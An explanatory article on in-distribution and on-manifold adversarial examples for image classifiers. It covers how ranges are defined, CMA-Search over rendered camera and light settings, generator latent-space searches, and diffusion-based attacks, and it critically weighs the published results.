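# Within-range adversarial inputs: errors on inputs a trained model should already handle

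## What does it mean for an input to be within a model's range?

The *range* of a machine-learning model is the set of inputs it should handle, though researchers define the boundary of that set differently. A *within-range failure* is an input in this set that has a clear correct answer but that the model gets wrong. If someone finds such an input by deliberate search rather than by chance, it is a *within-range adversarial input*. Research papers mostly use the terms "in-distribution adversarial example" or "on-manifold adversarial example". A model can handle nearly every ordinary input correctly and still fail on particular inputs that look no harder than the rest. Researchers have studied these failures mostly in image classifiers, which take the pixel values of a picture and output one label from a fixed list.

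Take an invented example. An engineer wants a classifier that tells mugs from jugs. She photographs several hundred of each on a turntable, choosing the angle at random every time, and trains the classifier on 100,000 of these pictures. Her procedure (pick an object, pick an angle, press the shutter) fixes how probable each possible photograph is. That probability law is the *training distribution*, written $\mathcal{D}$. She then takes 10,000 new photographs in the same way, and the classifier mislabels 50 of them. The share of randomly drawn within-range inputs that a model gets wrong is its *test error*,

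$$\Pr_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\,[\,f(x)\neq y\,],$$

where $x$ is a photograph, $y$ its correct label and $f(x)$ the classifier's output. Her estimate is 0.5%. Then she turns one blue mug from 40 degrees, where the classifier labels it correctly, to 43 degrees, and the output changes to "jug". Nothing about 43 degrees is unusual, and the training set holds thousands of pictures taken near that angle. She has not retrained anything either. The model has *frozen weights*, meaning that its learned parameters stay the same, and only the input has moved.

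A classifier can have a low test error and still fail close to every photograph it gets right. Suppose that for each object it fails in sixty narrow ranges of angle, each 0.03 degrees wide, spaced six degrees apart. These ranges add up to 1.8 degrees out of 360, so the test error on photographs taken from random angles would be about 0.5%, yet no photograph is more than three degrees from a failure. Some researchers therefore also report an *attack rate*, the share of correctly handled inputs for which a search finds a failure nearby. Here, a thorough search of three degrees either way would give an attack rate of 100%.

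### The classic adversarial perturbation

Research on adversarial inputs began with small changes to pixels. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a network output a chosen wrong label. They found one for every sample they tried, usually too faint to see, and coined the name "adversarial examples". Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, fixed the size of the change in advance and computed it in a single step. They moved every pixel by the same small amount in whichever direction raises the model's loss, a number that grows as the model gives the correct label less probability. On a network trained on photographs, a shift about as large as the smallest step in an 8-bit image was enough to change the label.

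The usual formula today for a *classic adversarial perturbation* is

$$\max_{\delta}\; L\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon .$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $\delta$ is the list of changes to the pixels, and $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any pixel, which may not exceed a small bound $\epsilon$. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put this maximisation inside training, so the model learns from the worst allowed version of each image. They described the allowed changes as a set, which for images should capture what people see as similar.

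That constraint does not refer to the training distribution. In a collection of handwritten characters, some background pixels have the same value in every image. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2018) points out that a perturbation that changes those pixels produces an image with probability zero under the data distribution. Goodfellow and his co-authors had already written that the flaw appears at points of low probability, while the model does well on naturally occurring data. A defender of the model can therefore say that nobody built it for such inputs. That defense does not apply to the mug at 43 degrees, provided everyone agrees that it lies within the range.

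### Four ways to fix a range

A classifier whose only labels are "mug" and "jug" will give one of them to a picture of a lorry too, so we can't use its output to decide whether an input is within its range. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that we can't expect a classifier trained only on its own classes to identify inputs from outside them. The boundary has to come from another source, and researchers have used four.

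The clearest way to tell whether an input is within range is to check it against a record of the settings that produced the data. Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, rendered about half a million images of three-dimensional objects with a graphics program, so they knew the settings for every image. Ten numbers describe the camera, and eleven describe each of the scene's one to four lights. The camera's distance from the centre, for instance, is a random draw between 0.5 and 8 units. An image is within range if its numbers fall inside the stated intervals, which anyone can check exactly. The paper's search method, CMA-Search, looks for errors only within those intervals. The range includes upside-down views under brightly coloured lamps, which few people would call ordinary pictures. It leaves out almost all the other variation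 in real photographs, since every object has the same plain material and the background never changes. Nobody has these settings for pictures collected from the web, and Madan and colleagues called their results on ImageNet, a large collection of such pictures, only approximately in-distribution.

Where the settings are unknown, a researcher can train a *generative model*, a program that turns a short list of numbers into a realistic image, and take its outputs as the range. The space of these lists is called the *latent space*. The method assumes that realistic images lie on or near a surface, called the *data manifold*, that has few dimensions compared with the space of all pixel arrangements. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) reports two estimates for photographs of scenes such as bedrooms, one of about 20 dimensions and the other of about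 45, in a pixel space of 150,528 dimensions.

A perfect generator would produce exactly the set of legitimate images, as Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018) note in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*. Real generators produce some images that are not legitimate and fail to produce some that are. Song and colleagues searched a generator's latent space for handwritten digits that fooled two classifiers, then asked five paid workers to label each image and took the majority answer. The images kept the intended digit 86.6% of the time for one classifier and 88.8% for the other, but for the digit 1 the figures were only 48.3% and 57.3%. Around half of the apparent errors on 1s were therefore not clear errors by the classifier, since the workers' majority answer was not 1 either. It is harder to measure what a generator leaves out. If it cannot draw a certain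 kind of real image, a search through its latent space will never find the classifier's failures on images of that kind.

A task's rules can also define the range, regardless of how often an input occurs. A board position that legal play can reach is a valid input for a game-playing program even if it never appeared in training, though whether bizarre but legal Go positions should count is disputed. The same approach works for data in which some combinations of values are impossible. *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (2020) describes an algorithm that extracts such constraints and a search for adversarial inputs that satisfy them. Even when the attacker controlled only five randomly chosen features, about half of the attempts succeeded.

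A statement of purpose, like a rulebook, can define a model's range. *Using Semantic Information for Defining and Detecting OOD Inputs* (2023) contrasts the training distribution with an "intended distribution". For example, the training pictures may show birds on trees, while the user wants a classifier for birds on trees, water or snow. Defining the range by purpose suits the user, but it can include inputs that the training data didn't cover. An error on a bird in snow may show only that the training set had no snow in it.

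The remaining criterion is human judgement, under which an input is within range if people find it ordinary. Song and colleagues base their definition on it, counting any image that looks realistic to people as a failure if the classifier labels it differently than people do. They note that this is broad enough to include the classic perturbations as a special case, because a person cannot see the added noise. Human judgement alone therefore cannot distinguish the mug at 43 degrees from a mug with an invisible pattern laid over it.

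Researchers' own impressions of what looks ordinary are also unreliable. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) had 346 participants rate images from six published attacks, three that alter colours and three that use diffusion models (a kind of image generator). None of the six produced images that passed as unmodified. To pass, the altered images had to look no more tampered with than the originals, within a tolerance. This standard is sensible because ImageNet photographs are often blurred or badly lit, and demanding photographic perfection would exclude real data.

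A single picture can be within range by one of these definitions and outside it by another. If the engineer's camera also photographs the mug from directly below, that view is within the range set by the camera's settings. But a generator trained on few such views may be unable to produce it, and a person shown the picture may see only a disc.

### Support and typical region

The term "in-distribution" has two meanings. It can mean that an input lies in the distribution's *support*, which is everything the distribution could produce, however improbable, or in its *typical region*, the part of the support where nearly all samples fall. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) shows how much the two can differ. Suppose images are produced by adding independent bell-curve noise to every pixel value of a uniform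 grey image. The plain grey image has the highest probability density, but a sample practically never resembles it. With $d$ pixel values and noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, almost all samples lie in a thin shell at a distance close to $\sigma\sqrt{d}$ from the grey image. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has $d = 3072$, so the shell is about $55\sigma$ away.

The formal definition compares how surprising an input is with the average surprise. For a single input, $x$ is typical if

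$$\big|\,-\log p(x) - H(p)\,\big|\le\epsilon ,$$

where $p$ is the probability density and $H(p)$, the entropy, is the average of $-\log p(x)$ over samples. The grey image fails this test because it is not surprising enough. It is still in the support, and so is every other image, since bell-curve noise can in principle produce anything. For a distribution like this one, "in the support" excludes nothing.

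Some papers define a model's range by the support of the data distribution, and others by its typical set. Stutz and colleagues use the support. They count on-manifold examples because these have non-zero probability, and with an exact generator their search finds hard images regardless of how likely those images are. *SCOPED* (2025), a paper on detecting unfamiliar inputs, places in-distribution data in the typical set. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) object that the typical set is arbitrary, and according to *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020), the idea is hard to extend beyond simple distributions. The term "out-of-distribution" is also ambiguous, and Farquhar and Gal distinguish four meanings of it in *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*.

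Most of this difficulty disappears when every setting is an independent uniform draw from an interval. All allowed inputs then have the same density, so the two sides of the formula's difference are equal everywhere and the whole support is typical. The turntable works like this, so 43 degrees is as typical as any other angle. If the engineer had downloaded shop photographs instead, most would show a mug from the front with its handle to one side. A view from below would then be in the support but far from the typical region, and a failure there would be much less surprising because the model would have seen few examples like it.

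### Keeping the true answer fixed

An input can be within the range and still be a bad test if its correct label has changed. If a search bends the stroke of a handwritten 5 until it closes into a 6, a classifier that outputs "6" is correct. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022) therefore separates two checks that a tester must make, first that a generated input is valid and then that it has kept its original label.

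For classic perturbations researchers mostly assume the label away, on the grounds that a tiny change cannot turn one object into another. Larger changes need an explicit condition. Stutz and colleagues define an on-manifold adversarial example for an image $x$ with label $y$ as a changed version $\tilde{x}$ such that

$$f(\tilde{x})\neq y\quad\text{but}\quad p(y\mid\tilde{x})>p(y'\mid\tilde{x})\ \text{ for every other label } y'.$$

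Here $p(y\mid\tilde{x})$ is the probability, under the true data distribution, that an image exactly like $\tilde{x}$ carries the label $y$. The condition requires the original class to remain the most probable one, so a classifier that always output the most probable label would have no such examples. Stutz and colleagues use this condition to dispute an older theoretical argument that accuracy and robustness must conflict, because the adversary in that argument could change the true label.

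The definition is exact, but nobody knows $p$ for real photographs. Stutz and colleagues work around this by training one generator per class, so that a search starting from a 5 can only produce what the generator for 5s produces. Song's trouble with the digit 1 shows the risk of trusting a generator's label. Labels can be doubtful even when the settings used to generate an image are known. Stutz and colleagues also built a synthetic dataset of the letters A to J, rotated by up to a quarter turn either way, and a capital I with serifs looks a lot like an H when laid on its side. The definition also accepts an image that is 51% likely to be a mug and 49% likely to be a jug, but a within-range failure needs a wider margin, so that the correct answer is clear. Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) got such a margin in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* by proposing a contest on an unambiguous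 set of pictures of birds and bicycles.

Fazlija and colleagues use human judgment in place of the true distribution, so the correct label is the one most annotators give. This is practical and probably good enough for labeling mugs, but it makes human error impossible by definition. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) raises this objection to any definition of a mistake as a departure from human output.

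### The names in use

Researchers use five terms with overlapping but different meanings, including "in-distribution", "on-manifold" and "natural". "In-distribution", the term Madan and colleagues use, describes an input relative to the training distribution, but it can refer to either the distribution's support or its typical region. An "on-manifold" input lies on the surface of realistic data, which in practice usually means that a generator produced it. "Natural" is the least reliable of the five terms. In *NatADiff* (2025) it refers to images from a diffusion model, and elsewhere it means unaltered photographs that a classifier gets wrong.

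"Semantic" describes the kind of change made to an input, not whether the result is in-distribution. Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (2019), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, alter colour and texture, often by large amounts, while trying to keep the picture looking like a photograph. "Unrestricted" is the broadest term and means only that there is no bound on pixel changes. Brown and colleagues still include small pixel changes under it, along with rotations and simply guessing inputs until one causes an error. *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2019) applies both "unrestricted" and "on-the-manifold" to the same images, and Fazlija and colleagues criticise the imprecision throughout this literature. A recoloured mug that the engineer's classifier mislabels is a semantic and an unrestricted adversarial example whatever its new colour,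 but it is an in-distribution one only if a mug like it could have appeared on her turntable.

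## How does a search over known scene settings find failures?

When the settings behind every training image are recorded, someone can search for failures by moving the camera and lamps instead of changing the pixels. Madan, Sasaki and colleagues (2025) did this with CMA-Search in *In-Distribution Adversarial Attacks on Object Recognition Models Using Gradient-Free Search*. Starting from images that a classifier labelled correctly, they found errors inside the training distribution in over 71% of cases by moving only the camera, and in 42% by moving only the lamps. How surprising these rates are depends on how often the same classifiers fail on random images and how far the search had to go.

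### One run of the search

The name comes from the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES), a general method for optimising a function by trying out points, without calculating slopes. Four years before the journal version, *Small in-distribution changes in 3D perspective and lighting* (Madan, Sasaki and colleagues, 2021) gave the following procedure for the camera.

1. Render an object, check that the classifier labels it correctly, and note the ten camera settings: three numbers for the camera's position, three for the point it aims at, three for which way is up, and one for the width of the lens's view.
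2. Draw a batch of new settings from a ten-dimensional bell curve (a multivariate normal distribution) centred on the original ones.
3. Render an image from each and run the classifier. If any label is wrong, stop and return that image.
4. Otherwise rank the batch by the probability that the classifier gave to the right label, lowest first.
5. Use the best-ranked settings to move and reshape the bell curve, then return to step 2. Give up after 15 rounds.

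Step 5 is what separates this from blind sampling. A simplified form of the update appears in the work of Venkatesh, Wong and Kolter (2023), in *Adversarial robustness in discontinuous spaces via alternating sampling & descent*. If $\mu$ is the centre of the bell curve and $C$ its covariance matrix, which sets how widely it spreads in each direction, the new values are

$$\mu' = \mu+\alpha\sum_i w_i\,(x_i-\mu),\qquad C'=\sum_i w_i\,(x_i-\mu)(x_i-\mu)^{\top}.$$

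Here the $x_i$ are the sampled settings and $\alpha$ controls how far the centre moves. The weights $w_i$ add up to 1 and are zero for all but the best few samples. Suppose that lowering the camera on the engineer's mug or moving it left barely changes the classifier's confidence in "mug", but doing both cuts it from 0.9 to 0.6. The centre then shifts down and to the left, and the cloud of samples stretches along that diagonal, so the next batch contains more views of this kind. The procedure needs only the classifier's output, so it works even when the model's internals are hidden.

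### Why slopes help less than usual

Most attacks on pixels follow the gradient, which lists how fast the loss changes as each input number changes. Changing one pixel value by an invisible amount barely affects the loss, but when an image has 150,528 pixel values, these small effects add up. The camera's position has only three numbers, so only three such effects can add up.

Madan and colleagues tried gradient descent, using a renderer that can compute gradients for camera settings. They had difficulty finding errors this way, which they attributed to the low number of dimensions. This is plausible because, with so few directions to move in, the search can soon reach a point where every small step makes the classifier more confident again. It then stops, even if a failure lies just beyond.

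Venkatesh and colleagues put more weight on the shape of the function. If an object turns slightly, a strip of background can come into view from behind it, changing many pixels at once and making the loss jump. The gradient on one side of a jump doesn't show what the loss is on the other side, but a random sample can land there. The researchers still expected gradients to be useful over short distances, so their method draws a batch of samples as CMA-ES does, moves each one a few steps along its gradient, and then ranks the batch. They report that it outperforms existing methods on scene settings.

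A 2025 student project at Carnegie Mellon got a result that fits neither account well. The students looked for camera moves that break models which estimate depth from a picture. Gradient-based search converged faster and found larger errors than both random sampling and CMA-ES. This held for every way they represented the camera's rotation, though some gave smoother paths. However, their searches sometimes pushed the camera through surfaces in the scene, which caused large spikes in error. Still, the project is a reason to doubt that a small number of dimensions is enough to make gradient-based search fail.

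### Does the search stay inside the range?

A normal distribution is unbounded, so a search that samples scene settings from one can draw values outside any finite interval. Madan and colleagues write that their constraints ensure that the errors are in-distribution, but their printed pseudocode renders the image right after sampling the settings. It does not check whether the settings are within the allowed intervals, and it does not clip or resample values that fall outside them.

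The code may well enforce the bounds that the pseudocode omits, since the authors used pycma, a public implementation of CMA-ES that can do this if the user supplies them. The pseudocode clearly simplifies the step size too. It starts with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, which would move the camera by about 1.6 units on average in the first round. The average failure they report lies much closer than that, so they presumably used a smaller step. They don't say how they handled the bounds, although there are at least 22 methods for keeping CMA-ES within limits and the choice affects how well it performs.

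The omission probably matters little for most of the camera settings. The camera sits between 0.5 and 8 units from the centre, and a typical failure moves it about 0.3 units. Only about 8% of starting positions lie that close to either limit. The "up" setting matters only as a direction, and every direction is allowed.

The camera's aim point is a bigger concern because its allowed interval depends on the camera's coordinates, which the stated rule multiplies by 0.3. Madan and colleagues printed the settings for four pairs of images in 2021, and in one pair the aim point moves from 0.38 to 0.97 along one axis while the camera ends up about 1.8 units from the centre. Applied to each coordinate separately, the rule would allow no more than about 0.3 on that axis. Even multiplying the camera's whole distance from the centre by 0.3 gives only 0.55. Unless the number is a misprint or the rule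 only roughly describes the code, this failure is outside the range.

The other three pairs look much more like the mug at 43 degrees. In one of them, the label changes when the camera moves about 4% farther away, swings round by roughly one degree, and shifts its aim by a similarly small amount.

### What the search found

Madan and colleagues built a training set covering 11 categories of object, including chairs, guitars and pistols. For each category, they took 40 three-dimensional models from ShapeNet, a public library, and rendered each model 1,000 times under random camera and light settings. This produced 440,000 images, which they round to half a million. They then trained four convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image, and three transformers, which cut the image into patches and relate the patches to each other.

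The table compares the attack rates with the test error on new random images of the same objects. The test errors come from the 2021 version. The breakdown of attack rates and shifts comes from a later preprint, which gives the same main figures as the journal version, 71% and 42%. A "shift" is the average distance between the original settings and the settings at which the model failed, as a percentage of their range.

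| Network | Test error | Camera attack rate | Camera shift | Light attack rate | Light shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 25% | 71% | 1.83% | 42% | 6.52% |
| ResNet18, pretrained | 24% | 58% | 1.79% | 36% | 5.36% |
| Anti-aliased network | 18% | 45% | 2.32% | 40% | 7.03% |
| Truly shift-invariant network | 20% | 53% | 2.22% | 25% | 6.72% |
| ViT (transformer) | 42% | 85% | 1.34% | 65% | 4.63% |
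| DeiT (transformer) | 37% | 85% | 1.27% | 51% | 4.54% |
| DeiT, distilled (transformer) | 36% | 86% | 1.22% | 55% | 4.49% |

The camera's coordinates run from −8 to 8, so a shift of 1.83% is about 0.3 units if "range" means that full width. For a camera at the average distance, that is a sideways swing of about four degrees. Light settings had to change more before the label switched, and for every network the search succeeded less often with light than with the camera.

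Each attack rate comes from 20 starting images, and the measurement was repeated ten times. If the repeats used fresh images, that gives 200 starts and a margin of error of about six percentage points for the 71%. In that case, the gap between ResNet18 and the transformers is probably real, but the gap between the two shift-resistant networks (45% and 53%) could easily be due to chance. If the repeats reused the same 20 images, the margins are much wider.

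The light attack rates also rose for all seven networks between the 2021 version and the later preprint, while the camera rates stayed the same, so the camera result looks steadier. In 2021 the light attack rate was 33% for ResNet18, and the anti-aliased network's was 20%, half its later figure. Madan and colleagues also changed how they reported distance: they originally gave the camera shift for ResNet18 as less than 3.6%, and the later preprint gives the average of 1.83%.

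An ordinary convolutional network can change its answer when a picture slides sideways by a pixel or so, partly because it discards pixels at regular intervals. Some researchers had blamed this for the brittleness of image classifiers in general, and others had blamed unbalanced training sets. The two shift-resistant networks in the table test the first explanation. The truly shift-invariant one removes the problem by design, and it kept its correct label 96% of the time under flat shifts but only 47% of the time under camera moves. A flat shift leaves the object's outline unchanged, while a camera move alters the outline and reveals or hides parts of the object, so a network can be immune to flat shifts but not to camera moves. The uniform sampling was meant to address the second explanation, since it leaves no viewpoint rare in the training data.

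Madan and colleagues also plotted the camera settings of the misclassified images and saw no clear pattern. People find upside-down objects and unusual viewpoints harder to identify, but the networks' errors were not concentrated in those cases. The researchers judged this by eye from plots of one group of settings at a time, so they could have missed a pattern that depends on a combination, such as a distant camera with a wide lens.

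### How many random draws would do as well?

A classifier with a test error of 25% is not very accurate, and anyone can find its failures by rendering a few images at random. If $e$ is the test error and each draw is independent, the chance of at least one error in $n$ draws is

$$1-(1-e)^n .$$

For $e=0.25$ and $n=10$ this is 94%. Five draws give 76%, which is already more than the 71% that CMA-Search achieved on ResNet18.

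Setting the formula equal to each network's camera attack rate and solving for $n$ gives between 3.0 draws (the anti-aliased network) and 4.4 (the distilled DeiT) for all seven networks, with ViT at 3.5. One could therefore predict the camera attack rates fairly well from the test errors alone. The four convolutional networks rank in the same order on both measures, and the three transformers, which have the highest test errors, have attack rates within a point of each other. ViT may do worse than ResNet18 under CMA-Search mainly because it learned the task less well from this amount of data.

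The formula slightly overestimates how often random draws find a failure. A search that starts from a correct label more often starts from an easy object, and further views of that object contain fewer errors than the average test error suggests. But CMA-Search had many more than five tries. The papers do not give the batch size, but the usual default for ten settings is ten samples, which makes 150 renders over 15 rounds. Even for an object with a 3% error rate, 150 random draws from the whole range would find at least one failure 99% of the time.

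The attack rate on its own therefore gives almost no information beyond the test error. But random draws cannot find a failure close to the starting position. Two random camera positions in this set-up are typically 6.7 units apart, which is 42% of the range and over twenty times the average shift for ResNet18. The case that CMA-Search discovered something about these networks therefore depends on the shift column.

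That column suggests that the failures are scattered among the successes. If a quarter of the points on a straight line across the range were wrong, and they all sat together at one end, the average distance from a correct point to the nearest wrong one would be 37.5% of the line's length. To bring that average down to 1.83%, the wrong points would have to form about ten separate stretches. Real scene settings have more directions to search in, so fewer separate regions would be enough, but a single block of hard views cannot easily explain the measurements.

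The distances are averages over successful searches only, and for ResNet18 the search found no error in 29% of cases. They also depend on the step size, since a search that starts with small steps and stops at the first error tends to give a short distance. But the first error found may not be the nearest one, so the distance to the nearest error may be even smaller.

Neither the 2021 version nor the later preprint reports a random search of the same small neighbourhood with the same number of renders, which would have settled much of this. If only 1% of the settings close to a correctly labelled image failed, random search would find a failure within 150 tries 78% of the time, and reshaping the bell curve would be unnecessary. The comparison would also give the share of nearby settings that fail, which is arguably more useful than the attack rate. Venkatesh and colleagues did include random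 search, grid search and plain CMA-ES as baselines. They note that picking the worst of ten random transformations is a workable attack for flat rotations and shifts, but is not guaranteed to work with the larger number of settings in a three-dimensional scene.

The renderer records which object it drew, so the correct label is always known, but a person might still be unable to recognise the object in the image. With the camera 8 units away and the widest lens, the frame spans about 19 units at the object's distance, so an object one unit across would fill about a twentieth of the frame's width. Madan and colleagues chose the lens limits by trial so that objects would not look too small, but they do not report asking people to label the images. Some of the 25% test error may therefore come from images that nobody could label. This matters less for the failures that CMA-Search finds, because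 each one is close to an image that the classifier got right and will usually be about as easy to recognise.

The rendered images are good evidence that failures can lie very close to successes in classifiers that are often wrong. The same paper's evidence for classifiers that are almost always right comes from artificial data made of plain lists of numbers.

### Earlier searches, and real photographs

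Madan and colleagues list several earlier searches for viewpoints that cause errors. Engstrom and colleagues fooled networks by rotating and shifting 2D images, and Alcorn and colleagues (2019) did so by showing familiar objects in strange poses. Liu and colleagues (2019) wrote a renderer that computes gradients and used it to alter the camera, the lighting or the object's surface.

According to Madan and colleagues, none of these searches was designed to stay within the training distribution. A network trained mostly on upright school buses may fail on one lying on its roof only because the pose is unfamiliar. Training and searching on the same uniform distribution rules out that explanation. Venkatesh and colleagues similarly objected that most earlier work put no limits on the scene settings and used unrealistic objects. They used traffic signs and limited the settings to conditions that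 a self-driving car would meet. Choosing the range to suit a practical use gives up some variety, but it yields images that a model would need to handle.

Photographs are harder to search than renders because they come with no list of settings to change. In 2021 Madan and colleagues used a program that takes a single picture, splits it into flat layers at different depths and redraws it from a slightly different position. CMA-Search could then move the camera along three axes, but could not change its aim, the lens or the light. With small movements, it found errors in a ResNet trained on ImageNet and in CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on images with captions. The published examples include predictions that change from macaque to baboon, from rifle to flute and from tractor to lawn mower.

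These examples show that nearby failures are not limited to rendered objects with a plain surface and a constant background. They do not show how common the failures are, because the 2021 version gives no attack rate for photographs. Madan and colleagues left out the blurry pictures that the redrawing program sometimes produced, but subtler flaws in the remaining pictures could also have caused errors. In the journal version, they add Co3D, a collection of real objects filmed from many angles, and report that the findings extend to it. Real footage from several sides is a better check than views a program generates from one side. The rates in the 2021 experiments are for classifiers from that year or earlier, an older generation of models.

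## How does a search work when the range must be learned from data?

For photographs with no recorded scene settings, a search can instead move through the latent space of a generative model, whose outputs serve as the range. This works for faces, handwriting or anything else with enough examples. But when such a search turns up an apparent failure, the generator may be at fault rather than the classifier.

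### Encode, move, decode

Suppose the engineer no longer has her turntable, only her 100,000 photographs. She trains two networks together. An *encoder* compresses a photograph into, say, ten numbers, called its *latent code*, and a *decoder* turns ten numbers back into a photograph. To search near the blue mug, she encodes its picture, changes the ten numbers slightly, decodes the result and runs the classifier on the new picture. Moving the code in one direction may turn the handle, and moving it in another may darken the glaze, but she does not choose what each number controls.

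Stutz and colleagues write this search as

$$\max_{\zeta}\; L\big(f(\operatorname{dec}(z+\zeta)),\,y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\zeta\|_\infty\le\eta ,$$

where $z=\operatorname{enc}(x)$ is the code of the original image, $\zeta$ is the change to the code, and $\eta$ limits how far any one number in it may move. This is the formula for a classic perturbation with a decoder inserted before the classifier. Since the decoder is itself a neural network, the search can follow the gradient of the loss back through it to the code.

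The experiments used $\eta = 0.3$. For the learned generators, each code had ten numbers, all restricted to values between −2 and 2. The search took up to 40 gradient steps from each of five random starting points near $z$ and stopped as soon as the label changed. This search was very local, since a box reaching 0.3 either way covers 15% of the allowed width in each direction and about six billionths of the ten-dimensional volume.

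An earlier method, from Zhao, Dua and Singh's *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples* (2018), sampled codes at random around the original input's code instead of following a gradient. Another, by Song and colleagues, started from a random code instead of a real image.

Stutz and colleagues use a separate generator for each class so that generated images have the correct label, but this works only as well as the generators are trained. The generator for 5s may have learned from some badly written 5s that look like 6s, so it could produce images that look like 6s but are labeled 5.

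Encoding also causes a problem, because the decoded copy of a photograph never exactly matches the original. If the copy blurs the mug's handle, the classifier may misclassify it before the search begins. A careful tester would run the classifier on the copy first and discard the cases where it already fails.

### FONTS, where the decoder makes no mistakes

Stutz and colleagues also wanted a dataset whose data manifold they knew exactly, so they built the synthetic letters mentioned earlier and called the set FONTS. A program takes a letter from A to J in one of 1,000 typefaces and applies a random shift, shear, scaling and rotation to produce a 28-by-28-pixel image. The latent code consists of the letter, the typeface and the numbers that set the transformation. An attack keeps the letter and typeface fixed and changes the transformation, so every image it produces is one the program could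 have drawn.

The program is differentiable, so the search can use gradients here too. Gradients worked poorly when Madan and colleagues searched over camera moves, but a flat letter has no hidden side that can suddenly come into view, so the loss probably changes more smoothly. Even so, Stutz and colleagues found that failures on the manifold were much harder to obtain than failures from classic perturbations.

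FONTS can also be used to check whether an attacked image has left the range, by searching for the nearest image the program could have drawn from the same letter and typeface. For classic perturbations, the nearest such image was almost always the original test image, so the added noise had moved the image straight off the manifold rather than along it.

Attacks were less reliable with learned generators. Some changes made sense, such as an 8 that lost its tail or a pullover that lost its collar, but one generator trained on FONTS produced an irregular "A" that was not on the true manifold. Stutz and colleagues acknowledge that when they attacked small photographs of celebrities' faces, most of the resulting images were not very realistic. These problems came from the generators, and newer ones produce far more realistic faces.

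### Searching for a pair of images

Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2017), in *The Robust Manifold Defense*, searched for two codes at once. They wanted two generated images that nearly coincide but get very different outputs from the classifier:

$$\max_{z,\,z'}\; L\big(f(\operatorname{dec}(z)),\,f(\operatorname{dec}(z'))\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\operatorname{dec}(z)-\operatorname{dec}(z')\|_2\le 2r+\epsilon .$$

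The limit comes from attacking a defence that replaces every input with the closest image the generator can produce, then classifies the replacement. Let $r$ be the largest distance allowed between an input and its replacement, and let $\epsilon$ be the size of the attacker's change. The replacements for the original and changed inputs are then at most $2r+\epsilon$ apart. If an attack on the defence exists, the generator must be able to produce two images within that distance that the classifier labels differently.

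A test of the search used a classifier that labels celebrities' faces as male or female. After 10,000 steps, 93% of the pairs were close enough to count as valid, meaning the two images differed by less than 0.0005 in average squared difference per colour value. If colour values run from 0 to 1, that is a typical difference of under six steps on the usual 255-step scale. The classifier gave the two images different labels in 57% of the valid pairs.

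The 57% is not a failure rate, because even a perfect classifier has such pairs if it uses both labels. If the code changes smoothly from a face labelled "male" to one labelled "female", the picture changes gradually, but the label has to switch somewhere, and the pictures on either side of the switch are almost identical. Jalal and colleagues found that their pairs tended to mix features of both classes, as one would expect near such a switch. Many of these faces may have no clear correct label. A person would have to look at each pair, and one of the classifier's two answers is an error only if both pictures clearly show the same class.

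The size of the change in the classifier's confidence is more informative. Jalal and colleagues measured it with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of output probabilities are the same. The average over valid pairs was 2.47, roughly the value for a drop from 95% to 6% confidence in one label. After they retrained the classifier on such pairs, it still gave different labels to 22% of the pairs in a new search, but the average divergence was only 0.08. The classifier had become unsure about borderline faces, which seems right.

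Jalal and colleagues used a version of the search that starts from a real image to attack Defense-GAN, a published defence of the replacement kind. They cut its accuracy on handwritten digits to 3%, compared with 55% under an earlier attack with the same limit on pixel changes. The defence relied on the classifier correctly labelling images that the generator could produce, and a latent search looks for errors on exactly those images.

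### Steering a diffusion model

A *diffusion model* starts from random noise and removes some of it at each of many steps until a picture remains. A prompt such as "burger" steers those steps. An attacker can also steer them towards pictures that a classifier labels "banana", as Dai and colleagues did in 2024. According to *NatADiff*, their method tends to produce what is effectively a classic perturbation, because the picture made with the extra steering hardly differs from the one made without it. So even when an image comes straight from a generator, an almost invisible pattern can cause the classifier's error.

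The method in *NatADiff* tries to avoid this by steering towards pictures that contain elements of both classes. It builds on the observation that photographs which fool classifiers often contain something associated with the wrong class, as when a school bus beside a snowbank is labelled "snowplow". At each step, a network estimates the noise $n(x_t)$ in the current picture $x_t$, and the method replaces that estimate with

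$$\hat n = n(x_t) + (1-\mu)\,\omega\,v_y + \mu\,\rho\,v_{y\cap\tilde y} - s\,\beta_t\,g .$$

Here $v_y$ is how much the estimate changes when the prompt names the true class $y$, and $v_{y\cap\tilde y}$ is how much it changes when the prompt names both classes, as in "banana and burger". The term $g$ is the direction that raises the classifier's probability for the wrong class $\tilde y$, scaled to length 1, and $\beta_t$ is the noise level at that step. The weights $\omega$, $\rho$ and $s$ set the strength of each pull, and $\mu$ divides the steering between the true class and the overlap. In the settings listed for ViT-H, a large transformer, $\omega$ and $\rho$ are both 7.5 and $\mu$ is 0.2, so the pull is 6 towards the true class and 1.5 towards the overlap.

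Two more techniques are meant to keep the picture natural. The method computes $g$ from the classifier's average response to several transformed copies of the picture, because classic perturbations often stop working when an image is cropped or rotated. It also adds noise back at some steps and removes it again, so that it can correct a picture that has started to look unnatural. The method takes about 103 seconds per image, compared with 0.3 seconds for a standard pixel attack.

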